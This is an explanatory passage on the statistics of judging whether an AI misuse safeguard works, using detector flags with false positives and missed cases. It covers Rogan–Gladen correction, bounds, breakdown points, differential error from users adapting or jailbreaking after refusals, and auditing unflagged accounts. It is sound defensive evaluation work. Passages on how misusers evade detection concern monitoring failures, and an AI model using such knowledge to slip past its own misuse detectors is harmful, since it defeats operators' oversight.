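Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. The numerator subtracts the false flags, and dividing by the denominator scales up the rest to account for missed misusers. If s = 0.5 and f = 0.0002, about 200 of the 1,000 flags are false. The other 800 come from half of the misusers, so there are about 1,600 misusers and p0 is 0.16%.

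Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, point out that the formula is undefined when s = f, which means the detector is no better than chance. They also note that some combinations of s and f give a misuse rate below 0 or above 1. A detector with those values could not have produced the observed flag rate q, so the analyst should discard them. If the detector is better than chance, the remaining combinations satisfy f ≤ q ≤ s.

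Their example is a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In a separate study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infected people and wrongly flagged 1 of 32 uninfected people. Correcting for these error rates lowers the estimate to 2.4%, but its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. By their variance formula, about four fifths of the variance comes from estimating the false-positive rate from only 32 uninfected people.

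False flags matter even more when the outcome is as rare as misuse. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that estimates the daily share of views that go to content that breaks a policy, using a language model to label a random sample. Suppose the true rate is 0.1% and the model catches 90% of violations but also flags 0.1% of acceptable content. The measured rate is then 0.19%, nearly double the true rate. Catching every violation would only raise it to 0.20%. Dobi and colleagues therefore tune their labelling instructions mainly to avoid false flags, and apply the Rogan–Gladen correction once f reaches about a tenth of the measured rate.

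In the invented trial, a tenth of the flag rate without the safeguard would be 0.0001. Suppose the company can't promise anything that good, and can defend only ranges. It believes that s is between 0.3 and 0.9 and that f is between 0 and 0.0004, so up to about 400 flags in each group may be false. Raising either s or f within these ranges lowers the corrected misuse rate. With a higher s, the detector misses fewer misusers, and with a higher f, fewer of the flags are genuine. The extremes for the group without the safeguard are therefore

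$$\frac{0.001-0.0004}{0.9-0.0004} = 0.00067 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.001-0}{0.3-0} = 0.0033$$

So between 667 and 3,333 accounts per million misused the system without the safeguard. The same calculation gives 222 to 2,000 per million with it. Both ranges are much narrower than zero to a million, but they overlap, so the safeguard could have reduced misuse by as many as 3,111 accounts per million or increased it by as many as 1,333.

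### Comparing the two groups

The subtraction is too pessimistic if the detector is equally accurate in both groups. To get an increase of 1,333, the detector would have to catch 90% of misusers without the safeguard and only 30% with it. Molinari calls a range like this an outer region. It contains all the values that fit the data and the assumptions, but also some that don't. To find the sharp bounds, the analyst has to use the same s and the same f in both groups:

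$$q_0 = f + (s-f)\,p_0, \qquad q_1 = f + (s-f)\,p_1$$

Subtracting the equation for q0 from the one for q1 eliminates the separate f term:

$$q_1 - q_0 = (s-f)\,(p_1-p_0)$$

*Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on safety models in drug discovery, uses the same cancellation to compare a sample from a generative model with an archive. Three results follow if s is greater than f.

**The sign of the effect is known.** Since s − f is positive, p1 − p0 has the same sign as q1 − q0. The detector flagged fewer accounts with the safeguard, so misuse fell.

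**The true absolute change is at least as large as the change in flags.** Dividing by s − f gives

$$p_1-p_0 = \frac{q_1-q_0}{s-f}$$

Both s and f are between 0 and 1, so s − f is at most 1, and dividing the change in flags by it can't make that change smaller. The changes in flags and misuse are equal only if the detector is perfect. In the invented trial, flags fell by 400 per million, so misuse fell by at least 400 per million.

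**The relative change doesn't depend on s.** Applying the Rogan–Gladen formula to each group and dividing gives

$$\frac{p_1}{p_0} = \frac{(q_1-f)/(s-f)}{(q_0-f)/(s-f)} = \frac{q_1-f}{q_0-f}$$

The relative fall in misuse is therefore (q0 − q1)/(q0 − f). With no false flags (f = 0), it equals the relative fall in flags, 40%. A higher f makes the denominator smaller, so the calculated fall in misuse is larger.

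A detector that misses half of the misusers in each group halves both counts of genuine flags, so their ratio does not change. False flags add almost the same number to both counts, so total flags fall by a smaller proportion than genuine flags. If about 400 flags in each group are false, a drop in total flags from about 1,000 to about 600 means that genuine flags fell from about 600 to about 200, or by two thirds.

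With s between 0.3 and 0.9 and f between 0 and 0.0004, the extremes occur at the corners of the two ranges:

| s | f | Misusers per million without the safeguard | Misusers per million with it | Change | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 1,111 | 667 | −444 | −40% |
| 0.9 | 0.0004 | 667 | 222 | −445 | −67% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 3,333 | 2,000 | −1,333 | −40% |
| 0.3 | 0.0004 | 2,003 | 668 | −1,335 | −67% |

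Misuse fell by between 440 and 1,340 accounts per million, a relative reduction of between 40% and 67%. Both ranges are sharp because the effect changes smoothly as s and f move between the corners. Assuming equal accuracy rules out the increase of 1,333 accounts per million that the outer region included, without narrowing the ranges for s and f.

The absolute effect depends almost entirely on s, and the relative effect depends only on f. A company that cares about the relative effect can learn about false flags by reviewing flagged accounts. Learning s is much harder, because the company has to find misusers among the unflagged accounts.

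The company does not need to know the false-flag rate f if reviewers check every flag and count only the confirmed ones. The rate of confirmed flags is s × p in each group, so the ratio of the two rates equals p1/p0 whenever s is the same. If reviewers confirm 800 of the 1,000 flags and 400 of the 600, misuse fell by half. The calculation works even if f differs between the groups, but it depends on reviewers recognising misuse correctly.

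### What the assumptions contribute

Suppose the company drops its ranges for s and f, and assumes only that they are the same in both groups and that s exceeds f. The flag rates still limit both values, since f can't be above the lower flag rate, 0.0006, and s can't be below the higher one, 0.001. For example, f can't be 0.001, even though that rate could explain all the flags in the group without the safeguard. The detector would then have wrongly flagged about 1,000 innocent accounts in the group with the safeguard, where it flagged only 600 accounts in total.

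These limits put the effect between −1 and −0.0004. It is −0.0004 if the detector is perfect, and −1 if every account misuses the system without the safeguard and none does with it. The relative fall in misuse is between 40% and 100%. Finkelstein and colleagues prove sharp bounds on the overall misuse rate under the same assumptions, and their formula gives a range of 0.02% to 80% for the two groups combined. Equal accuracy can therefore be enough to determine the direction of the effect even when the amount of misuse remains very uncertain.

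The assumption that s exceeds f is much easier to defend than equality. Suppose instead that the detector flagged innocent accounts more often than misused ones. The flag rate in each group lies between s and f, so f would be at least 0.001, or one in a thousand innocent accounts. Since the detector flagged only 600 accounts in the group with the safeguard, at most 600,000 accounts there could be innocent, and at least 40% would have misused the system. A company that is sure fewer than 40% of its customers got help with fraud can rule this out.

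When a company estimates s and f from a small sample, the results may not clearly show that s is larger. *Beyond survivorship bias* advises against discarding the possibilities where s is not larger, and recommends reporting the uncertainty or using partial identification.

*Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* uses simulations to test how false positives affect the estimated odds ratio. When the test gave no false positives and missed the same share of infections in vaccinated and unvaccinated people, the estimate was typically 1% to 3% too high. When 1% of uninfected people tested positive, it was typically 8% to 38% too high, though some of these scenarios also had unequal sensitivity. An odds ratio that is too high makes a vaccine look less effective than it is.

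The results don't require the outcome to be rare. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* uses a hypothetical trial in which 80% of treated patients and 40% of the others respond. If the questionnaire detects 80% of true responders and wrongly counts 10% of non-responders as responders, the recorded rates are 66% and 38%. The difference shrinks from 40 percentage points to 28, and the ratio from 2 to about 1.7. Without the false positives, the recorded rates would be 64% and 32%, and the ratio would still be 2.

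The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* describes this shrinkage as the usual consequence of equal misclassification, with some exceptions. Algebraically, there are no exceptions for a yes-or-no outcome compared between two groups if s and f are each exactly the same in both groups and the sample is unlimited.

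In a finite sample, chance can exaggerate the fall in flags, and the correction magnifies that error along with the real fall. In the invented trial, flags fell by 400 per million accounts, give or take about 80. Dividing 320 by 0.9 and 480 by 0.3 widens the bounds on the fall in misuse from 444–1,335 accounts per million to about 360–1,600, which still excludes zero by a wide margin. With 10,000 accounts per group instead of a million, the company would expect about ten flags in one group and six in the other, too few to tell whether flags had fallen.

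### What "equally accurate" requires

Running the same detector with the same settings in both groups doesn't guarantee that its flags are equally accurate in both. Evidence for this comes from AI judges, language models that grade other models' answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the Rogan–Gladen correction to account for errors in their verdicts. A judge's accuracy can differ between the models it grades, so figures measured on one model may not be valid for another.

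*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this shortcut on exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. One judge was far better at grading Qwen's answers, with an s − f of 0.38 compared with 0.09 for Gemma's. Its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting them with shared accuracy figures put Gemma 33 points behind, because dividing by a small s − f magnified the error.

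In mathematics the two models were almost tied, with Gemma 0.3 points ahead, and the same judge's accuracy didn't differ clearly between them. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. So a company that checks its detector in both groups and finds no significant difference in accuracy hasn't shown that the accuracy is equal, especially if it checked only a small sample.

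Equal accuracy is also different from equal precision, because precision depends on how common misuse is as well as on the detector. If s and f are the same in both groups and f is 0.0002, about 200 flags in each group are false, and precision is 80% without the safeguard and 67% with it. If reviewers instead found 80% precision in both groups, there would be 200 false flags without the safeguard and 120 with it, so the false-flag rates would differ.

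Flag rates alone cannot disprove equal accuracy, because a perfect detector would be equally accurate with and without the safeguard and could produce any pair of flag rates. The company must justify the assumption on other grounds, and *Use of diagnostic likelihood ratio of outcome to evaluate misclassification bias* likewise recommends that researchers who compare groups in medical databases justify it each time. Stoye mentions evidence that a test may have lower sensitivity among people without symptoms, so the accuracy of even a fixed laboratory procedure can depend on who takes it.

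Let s0 and f0 be the detector's sensitivity and false-flag rate without the safeguard, and s1 and f1 the same quantities with it. The detector is equally accurate if

$$s_1 = s_0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad f_1 = f_0$$

Given whether an account was misused, its chance of a flag doesn't depend on which group it was in. Both equalities must hold for whole accounts over the full 30 days. Equal error rates per message don't guarantee this, because an account with more messages has more chances to be flagged.

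Equal sensitivity requires the detector to catch the same share of misusers in both groups. With the safeguard on, only those who got help despite it count as misusers, and they may be more careful than the ones it stopped. An equal false-flag rate requires the detector to flag the same overall share of innocent accounts in both groups. With the safeguard on, innocent accounts include those of people who tried to get help with fraud and failed.

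## When the safeguard changes what gets flagged

Suppose that 2,000 of the million accounts without the safeguard misuse the system. Of these, 1,000 belong to crude misusers, who ask openly for help with fraud, and the detector flags 90% of them. The other 1,000 belong to careful misusers, who disguise their requests, and the detector flags 10%. If there are no false flags, the detector records 900 + 100 = 1,000 flags, as in the trial.

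Either of two safeguards could reduce the flags to 600. One stops nobody, but 500 crude misusers notice it and become careful. The other stops 444 crude misusers and does not change anyone else's behaviour.

| Per million accounts | Crude misusers | Careful misusers | All misusers | Flags | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 500 crude misusers become careful | 500 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 600 | 30% |
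| Safeguard stops 444 crude misusers | 556 | 1,000 | 1,556 | 600 | 39% |

Flags fall by 40% in both cases, but misuse doesn't fall in the first and falls by 22% in the second. An analyst who assumed equal accuracy would report a 40% fall in misuse both times.

Statisticians call it differential error when flag accuracy differs between the groups with and without the safeguard. The second case can arise without evasion or a change in the detector, because careful misusers make up a larger share of those who remain once the safeguard is in place. A crude misuser still has a 90% chance of being flagged, and a careful one still has a 10% chance.

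### Stopping the careless

If a safeguard and a detector look for similar things, misusers who get past one will often get past the other. The bias can also go the other way. If the safeguard stopped 500 careful misusers and 389 crude ones, flags would again fall to 600, but misuse would fall by 44%.

Selection of this kind can badly distort the size of the effect, but it can't reverse the sign. Stopping a misuser removes at most one flagged account. If there are 400 fewer genuine flags, the safeguard must have stopped at least 400 misusers, provided that it provokes no new misuse and doesn't change anyone else's chance of a flag. Those 400 might be a small share of the total, such as 4% if the group without the safeguard has 10,000 misusers.

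A company that worries only about which misusers the safeguard stops can still conclude that misuse fell. That conclusion is wrong only if the remaining misusers became harder to catch or the detector flagged fewer innocent accounts.

### Blocked answers leave less to read

A safeguard can make misusers harder to catch even if they don't change their behavior, because the detector in the trial reads only exchanges that the model answered. If a misuser makes ten prohibited requests and the detector has an independent 20% chance of catching each answer, the chance of at least one flag without the safeguard is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If the safeguard blocks nine of the ten, that chance falls to 20%, but the account still counts as misused because the user got help once.

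The safeguard has done some good here, since the user got one answer instead of ten. However, the trial counts misused accounts, and that number hasn't changed. The problem is milder when the safeguard blocks half of the requests. The chance of a flag then falls to 67%, about three quarters of its level without the safeguard.

Blocking can also remove false flags. Some innocent questions look dangerous, such as a bank employee's question about how a scam works, and both the safeguard and the detector may react to them. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 flags without the safeguard are false, and the safeguard would block all 400 of the answers that led to them. The detector then correctly flags 600 accounts in each group, but total flags fall by 40%, from 1,000 to 600, because the company refused to answer 400 innocent people.

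People who try to misuse the system and fail have the opposite effect. The trial defines them as innocent, but their remaining conversations may look suspicious. If the safeguard stops 800 people and the detector flags 10% of them anyway, the group with the safeguard gets 80 extra false flags.

### Users adapt

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied what people do after a refusal. A language model's responses are partly random, so it can answer a prompt on one occasion and refuse it on another. Using public chat logs from 15 deployed models, Kireyev compared users whose risky prompts a model refused with users whose nearly identical prompts the same model answered. For about half of the models with precise estimates, a refusal lowered the share of users who wrote again by 3 to 17 percentage points. The rest showed no clear effect.

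When users wrote again after a refusal, 19.5% of their non-empty messages escalated the request or tried a jailbreak, compared with 6.5% after an answer. Some of the gap may exist because the refused users had more harmful aims to begin with. Still, the figures suggest that users can start adapting with their next message, so a 30-day trial will include some adaptation.

Both reactions affect how likely the detector is to flag a misuser. A misuser who gets some help and leaves after a refusal produces fewer answers for the detector to check. One who keeps trying may produce more answers, which raises the chance of a flag, or may disguise the requests better, which lowers it. Kireyev measured whether users continued, but not whether a detector could still detect their misuse, so the net change in sensitivity is unknown.

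### Recording changes along with the safeguard

Companies often release a safeguard together with other changes. For example, they may also store conversations for longer, add a report button, or send accounts with several blocks to a human reviewer. Any of these can change the number of flags even if misuse stays the same.

Better recording can make a good safeguard look harmful. Suppose misuse falls from 2,000 accounts to 1,200, but fuller logs raise the detector's sensitivity from 50% to 90%. Flags then rise from 1,000 to 1,080. If the safeguard's software instead fails to save some conversations, the safeguard looks better than it is.

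A drug can also change what doctors find. In a seven-year randomised trial of finasteride, published in 2003, men who took the drug had fewer diagnoses of prostate cancer overall but slightly more diagnoses of high-grade cancer. The prescribing information warned that the drug may increase the risk of prostate cancer. According to NEJM Journal Watch, researchers eventually came to believe that there were more high-grade diagnoses because the drug made these tumours easier to detect.

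A company can avoid some of these problems by making every change to logging and review in both groups at once, and by hiding from reviewers which group an account belongs to. But blocking still changes the conversations themselves.

### Bounds when accuracy can differ

If the company keeps its earlier ranges for s and f but no longer assumes that either is the same in both groups, the effect lies between −0.0031 and +0.0013, or from 3,111 fewer misused accounts per million to 1,333 more.

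Under equal accuracy these bounds were only an outer region. Without that assumption they are sharp, and the sign of the effect is unknown.

Few companies would believe that the detector might catch 90% of misusers in one group and 30% in the other. It is useful to calculate how far the two detection rates can differ before the conclusion changes.

### The breakdown point

The breakdown point is the smallest violation of an assumption that overturns a conclusion. Here the assumption is equal sensitivity and the conclusion is that misuse fell. With no false flags, the flag rates are q0 = s0 × p0 and q1 = s1 × p1. Solving each equation for the misuse rate and dividing gives

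$$\frac{p_1}{p_0} = \frac{q_1/q_0}{s_1/s_0} = \frac{0.6}{s_1/s_0}$$

Misuse fell if this is below 1, which happens when s1/s0 is above 0.6. In the case where 500 crude misusers became careful, s1/s0 was 0.6 (30% divided by 50%), so misuse hadn't changed.

A company that can't defend equality may still be able to defend a limit on the ratio. With no false flags and each sensitivity between 0.3 and 0.9, the bounds are:

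| Range for s1/s0 | Change in misused accounts per million | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | −1,333 to −444 | −40% |
| 0.8 to 1.25 | −1,733 to −278 | −52% to −25% |
| 0.6 to 1.67 | −2,133 to 0 | −64% to 0% |
| 0.5 to 2 | −2,333 to +333 | −70% to +20% |
| No limit | −2,667 to +889 | −80% to +80% |

With 1,000 and 600 flags, the 95% confidence interval for the flag ratio runs from about 0.54 to 0.66, so the company should want a sensitivity ratio above 0.66 to allow for sampling error.

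The breakdown point equals the ratio of the two flag rates. If a safeguard cuts flags by 90%, the conclusion that misuse fell holds until sensitivity drops to a tenth of its former level. If one version of a safeguard produces 5% fewer flags than another, a 5% relative drop in sensitivity is enough to explain the difference.

False flags add a second way for the conclusion to fail. *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error* (VanderWeele and Li, 2018) derives a condition that covers both. If misuse is the same in the two groups, the flag ratio q1/q0 is an average of s1/s0 and f1/f0, weighted by the shares of true and false flags in the group without the safeguard. An average can't be lower than both of its components, so a flag ratio of 0.6 with no true effect requires either s1/s0 or f1/f0 to be 0.6 or less. If the company can show that both are above 0.6, and that its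 detector is better than chance, misuse must have fallen.

VanderWeele and Li also show that, when misuse fell, p1/p0 is at most the flag ratio divided by the smaller of the two accuracy ratios. If both accuracy ratios are at least 0.8, then p1/p0 is at most 0.6/0.8, or 0.75, so misuse fell by at least a quarter. The company doesn't have to estimate s or f for this, only how much they could differ between the groups.

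If the company counts only flags that reviewers confirm, the false-flag ratio no longer matters, but the breakdown point changes. When reviewers confirm 800 flags without the safeguard and 400 with it, the conclusion that misuse fell fails only if sensitivity with the safeguard is at most half of what it is without it (s1/s0 ≤ 0.5). When they confirm 600 in each group, as in the innocent-questions example, any drop in sensitivity would mean that misuse rose.

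### How far can sensitivity fall?

A laboratory test had a ratio below 0.6 in a trial of Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine. Researchers checked whether people with a proven infection later had antibodies to a part of the virus that the vaccine doesn't contain. Harvard Medical School reports that 605 of 648 infected people who had received the placebo, or 93%, tested positive. Among infected people who had received the vaccine, the figure was 21 of 52, or 40%, according to NEJM Journal Watch. The ratio of the two rates is about 0.43.

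The sensitivity ratio was therefore about 0.43. If researchers had counted infections with this test alone, a vaccine that prevented none would have appeared to prevent 57% of them. A plausible reason is that vaccinated people had milder infections, which left less for the test to detect. A safeguard that lets one answer through instead of ten might similarly reduce a detector's sensitivity. We can't infer the ratio for any AI detector from the vaccine figures, but they show that it can fall below 0.6 even with random assignment and an unchanged test.

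### A three-point difference in a judge

When the true effect is small, a much smaller difference can reverse the sign. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives an example in which a company wants to know whether a new version of a customer-support system is better than the old one, and a language model judges whether the system's answers are correct.

The true share of correct answers rises from 63% to 65%, a gain of 2.0 points. On the old version's answers, the judge recognises 90% of correct ones and wrongly passes 5% of incorrect ones. On the new version's answers it recognises only 87% of correct ones, perhaps because it likes their style less. The judge therefore passes the following shares:

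$$\text{old: } 0.90\times0.63+0.05\times0.37=0.5855$$

$$\text{new: } 0.87\times0.65+0.05\times0.35=0.5830$$

The measured change is −0.25 points, so a real improvement looks like a small loss. Adding more test questions would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

In the notation for flags, Schultzberg's general formula is

$$q_1-q_0=(s_0-f_0)(p_1-p_0)+(s_1-s_0)\,p_1+(f_1-f_0)(1-p_1)$$

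The first term is the true effect, shrunk by the usual errors, and the other two are the bias from differential error. For the judge, the first term is +1.70 points (0.85 × 2.0), and the drop in sensitivity contributes −1.95 points (−3 × 0.65). For the safeguard that stopped 444 crude misusers, the fall in misuse accounts for 222 of the 400 missing flags, and the fall in sensitivity accounts for the other 178.

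The formula also shows that when the outcome is rare, a small change in the false-flag rate can distort the estimate much more than a similar change in sensitivity. In the fraud trial, a drop in sensitivity from 50% to 47% would change the estimated fall in misuse only from 40% to 36%, because sensitivity applies to about 0.1% or 0.2% of accounts. The false-flag rate applies to nearly all accounts, so a difference of 0.04 percentage points between the groups could by itself produce the whole observed drop of 400 flags.

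If the company in Schultzberg's example knows only that sensitivity and specificity each differ by at most three points between the versions, the true change lies between (−0.25 − 3)/0.85 and (−0.25 + 3)/0.85, or from −3.8 to +3.2 points. The company can learn almost nothing from this range about whether the new version is better.

### Errors that depend on the outcome

The same difficulty arises when a study records the outcome correctly but the treatment wrongly. Imai and Yamamoto derived sharp bounds for this situation in *Causal Inference with Differential Measurement Error* (2010). Their data came from a national forum in São Tomé and Príncipe, where organisers randomly assigned leaders to 148 groups discussing how the government should spend money. The question was whether groups moved towards their leader's preference. But researchers asked the leaders for their preferences about a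 week after the meetings, and some leaders may have reported the group's view because they had come to share it or wanted to look influential.

A direct comparison suggested that leaders shifted decisions towards their own view by 19 percentage points when the choice was between improving village roads and improving roads between major centres. When Imai and Yamamoto assumed only that the recorded preferences were better than random, the bounds on this effect ran from −86 to +100 points. Stronger assumptions about why leaders misreport lowered the upper bound to 19 points, but the range still included zero. Imai and Yamamoto proved that the range always includes zero without outside information.

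A rough outside figure then narrowed the range a great deal. In a survey before the forum, 19% of 266 citizens preferred the roads between major centres. If the same share of leaders did, the effect under the stronger assumptions lay between −75 and −46 points, opposite in sign to the direct comparison. Imai and Yamamoto call the assumption that leaders resembled citizens tenuous, so this is weak evidence about the leaders. It gives stronger support to the idea that a single outside figure can narrow the range more than a larger sample or a more sophisticated formula.

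They also calculated how much error there could be in the record before each original conclusion failed. Each side of a question has an error rate, which is the share of leaders on that side whom the record puts on the other. They set a ceiling on the sum of the two rates and raised it until the bounds on the effect touched zero. This happened at 24.6% for a question about primary and secondary schools, 14.2% for clinics and hospitals, 5.6% for spending or investing a windfall, and 0.2% for roads and public transport. The apparent effect was larger for hospitals than for schools (50 points against 35), but the finding on schools would still hold with more error.

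Kireyev applied this reasoning to the chat logs, in which a language model had labelled each response as a refusal or an answer. Responses that decline the request but offer something else are easy to mislabel. Suppose 100 responses are labelled refusals and 60 of those users write again, when 80 would have done so after an answer. If 25 of the 100 responses were really answers, and none of those 25 users wrote again, then 60 of the 75 users who were actually refused did. That is also 80%, so the apparent effect disappears. The threshold is therefore 25% of refusal labels being wrong.

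For the seven combinations of model and dataset with a clear negative effect, Kireyev's thresholds ran from 24% to 51%, which was 2.1 to 7.6 times the rate at which a second judge disagreed with the refusal labels. The formula somewhat overestimated the thresholds. When Kireyev changed the labels and reran the whole analysis for two of the seven, the effect's sign flipped at 24.5% instead of 28.9%, and at 17.6% instead of 31.5%. Both were still at least twice the observed disagreement. The margin was smaller for refusals labelled as answers, where three of the seven thresholds were only 1.2 to 1.5 times the observed rate.

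This is a sensible check that a company could run cheaply on its own logs. But responses that both judges mislabel don't count as disagreements, so disagreement isn't the same as error. Judges can also disagree far more about one model than about others. For one set of GPT-4o-mini conversations, the second judge reclassified 82% of the supposed refusals.

A company that runs a randomised trial knows which accounts had the safeguard, so its problem is error in the outcome, and it needs the condition from VanderWeele and Li. Kireyev's comparison is still a good model for applying that condition, because a breakdown point of 0.6 is of little use without some evidence of how far sensitivity fell.

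### Evidence on the sensitivity ratio

The company only has to show that s1/s0 is above about 0.66. It doesn't have to show that its detector is equally accurate in both groups, which is close to impossible with a small sample. Separate limits on s1 and s0 can be enough. For example, if sensitivity is at least 45% with the safeguard and at most 60% without it, the ratio is at least 0.75.

Limits like these have to come from cases where the truth is known. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) derives its bounds on what language models' labels can establish from this kind of outside validation. Methods that need less validation tend to assume that the problem doesn't occur. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) lets error rates vary with an item's difficulty but not between treatment groups. Zhou and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2026), in *Causal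 Inference with a Hidden Treatment*, recover the effect of an unrecorded treatment from two imperfect measurements, but the errors must be unrelated to each other and to the outcome.

To get known cases, the company could have testers seek help with fraud from accounts in both groups and count how many of those who succeed get flagged. Suppose 200 succeed in each group, and the detector flags 100 of them without the safeguard and 90 with it. The ratio is 0.9, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.73 to 1.11, so the whole interval is above 0.66.

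Such a test can detect differential error that arises because blocked answers leave the detector too little text to classify, or because the safeguard's software fails to save conversations. It would miss error caused by real misusers becoming more careful, because testers do what the company tells them. In the case where 500 crude misusers become careful, the detector still flags 90% of crude testers and 10% of careful ones in both groups, so the test would find a ratio of 1 when the true ratio is 0.6.

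The flagged accounts contain a clue that the testers can't provide. If reviewers can tell crude misuse from careful misuse, they would find these numbers:

| | Crude accounts flagged | Careful accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 900 | 100 |
| 500 crude misusers become careful | 450 | 150 |
| Safeguard stops 444 crude misusers | 500 | 100 |

A rise in careful flags from 100 to 150 is too large to be chance, and it suggests that people have adapted. With the testers' results, the company can also correct each kind of flag separately. This gives 450/0.9 + 150/0.1 = 2,000 misusers if people became careful, and 500/0.9 + 100/0.1 = 1,556 if the safeguard stopped people. Both totals are correct because the detector is equally accurate within each kind of misuser, even though it isn't overall.

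This calculation is weakest for the careful group. Each careful flag represents ten accounts, so chance variation of about 24 in the 150 flags shifts the estimate by about 240 misusers. The calculation would also miss a third kind of misuser, one careful enough never to be flagged. If the safeguard led 300 people to hide that well, the company would count them all as successes.

The timing of the drop in flags also offers weak evidence about its cause. A safeguard stops people from the first day, while evasion probably spreads over weeks, so a sudden drop that stays the same size fits better with the safeguard stopping misuse than with users evading detection. But some users change tactics in their next message, so evasion could also cause a sudden drop.

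For language-model judges, Schultzberg recommends that people label a sample of outputs from both versions, so the company can estimate the judge's accuracy on each and correct the result. That works well when 65% of answers are correct, because any sample contains plenty of correct and incorrect answers. Misuse is much rarer. When 500 crude misusers become careful, the detector misses 1,000 misusers in one group and 1,400 in the other, among more than 999,000 unflagged accounts in each group.

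## Narrowing the bounds by auditing a random sample

Reviewers can find some of those missed misusers only by reading accounts that the detector never flagged, where misuse is much harder to find than in flagged accounts. If 80% of flagged accounts are true misuse, a reviewer who reads ten of them will find about eight misusers, while a reviewer who reads ten unflagged accounts will almost certainly find none.

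The company can measure the detector's precision by reading flagged accounts, but not how many cases of misuse it misses. Even if the company confirms 800 of the 1,000 flags in the group without the safeguard, the detector's sensitivity could be anywhere from 0.08% to 100%.

Suppose precision is also 80% in the group with the safeguard, so reviewers confirm 480 misusers there. In the worst case for the safeguard, the detector missed no misusers in the group without it. Misuse then fell only if fewer than 320 of the 999,400 unflagged accounts in the group with the safeguard belong to misusers, so w1, the miss rate among those accounts, must be below 0.00032.

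### When only selected cases get labels

Researchers call it the selective labels problem when an earlier decision determines which cases have a known outcome. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, study it with 372,346 personal loan applications at Commonwealth Bank of Australia. About a third led to a loan, and 2.0% of those borrowers defaulted within five months. Nobody knows how many of the other applicants would have defaulted. Without further assumptions, the default rate for all applicants lies between 0.7% and 67%.

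To narrow this range, Rambachan and colleagues limit how much the unseen cases can differ from the seen ones. They assume that the default rate among applicants without a loan is Γ times the rate among borrowers with the same recorded characteristics, and that Γ lies within a stated range. If we ignore differences in those characteristics, the overall rate is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\times 2.0\% + \tfrac{2}{3}\times \Gamma \times 2.0\%$$

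With Γ between 1 and 2, the rate lies between 2.0% and 3.3%.

The same method gives breakdown points. Among borrowers, the average squared error of a credit score was 24% larger for people with below-median incomes than for those with higher incomes. That gap could disappear among all applicants only if we allow those without a loan to be at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar borrowers. A banker might be able to judge whether that is plausible.

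For flags, Γ is the miss rate among unflagged accounts divided by the precision. To be sure that misuse fell, the company would have to know that Γ is below 0.00032/0.8, or 1 in 2,500. Nobody can defensibly say whether unflagged accounts are a 2,500th or a 1,000th as likely to be misused as flagged ones. Rambachan and colleagues also assume that every kind of applicant has some chance of getting a loan, so that the bank sees at least a few outcomes of each kind. That assumption fails if reviewers read only flagged accounts, because an account below the detector's threshold then has no chance of review.

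Their framework can also use a proxy outcome that the bank sees for every applicant, such as default on a credit card. The analyst assumes that the proxy matches the true outcome as often for applicants without a loan as for borrowers. A company could use a second detector as the proxy, but it would have to assume that the detector agrees with reviewers equally often on flagged and unflagged accounts. That assumption is hard to believe when most flagged accounts involve misuse and almost no unflagged accounts do.

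Another option is to use random variation in who gets selected, as when a court assigns defendants at random to strict and lenient judges. A company can create this variation itself by sending randomly chosen unflagged accounts to its reviewers.

### How many clean audits are enough

Suppose a share w of unflagged accounts are misused and reviewers read n of them, chosen at random. The chance that they find no misuse is

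$$(1-w)^n \approx e^{-wn}$$

This chance is 5% when wn is about 3. If reviewers find no misuse in n accounts, the company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 3/n.

3/n falls to 0.00032 if reviewers read about 9,400 unflagged accounts from the group with the safeguard and find no misuse. At ten minutes per account, this would take one person about ten months. The company could then conclude that misuse fell, without assuming anything about the detector's sensitivity in either group.

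Auditing only the group with the safeguard still wouldn't show how far misuse fell, because the group without it may contain any number of missed misusers. If another 9,400 audits in that second group found none, its misuse rate, p0, would be bounded below 0.00112. The effect would then lie between −0.00064 and 0, with a joint confidence of about 90%, because the bound from either audit could be wrong.

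The accounts have to be a random sample. From the labels alone, we know only that 9,400 particular accounts are innocent, so the miss rate among all 999,400 could still be as high as 99%. The 3/n limit depends on the random draw, so it wouldn't apply if reviewers had picked the accounts themselves, however many they read.

### When reviewers do find misuse

A company shouldn't count on a clean audit. Even if the true miss rate is only 0.0001, the chance of finding no misuse in 9,400 accounts is about 39%. Each misuser that reviewers find raises the limit:

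| Misusers found | 95% limit on the miss rate after 9,400 audits | Audits needed for a limit of 0.00032 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00032 | 9,400 |
| 1 | 0.00050 | 14,800 |
| 2 | 0.00067 | 19,700 |
| 5 | 0.00112 | 32,900 |

The limits in this table are valid only if the company fixes the sample size in advance, so it can't keep auditing until the results fit a row. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, simulated 200 audits of up to 3,000 cases and recalculated the usual 95% interval after every case. The interval contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of the audits. A confidence sequence, an interval designed for repeated checking, did so in 99.5% of them but was wider on average. It also requires a stable misuse rate, so the company shouldn't update the safeguard during the audit.

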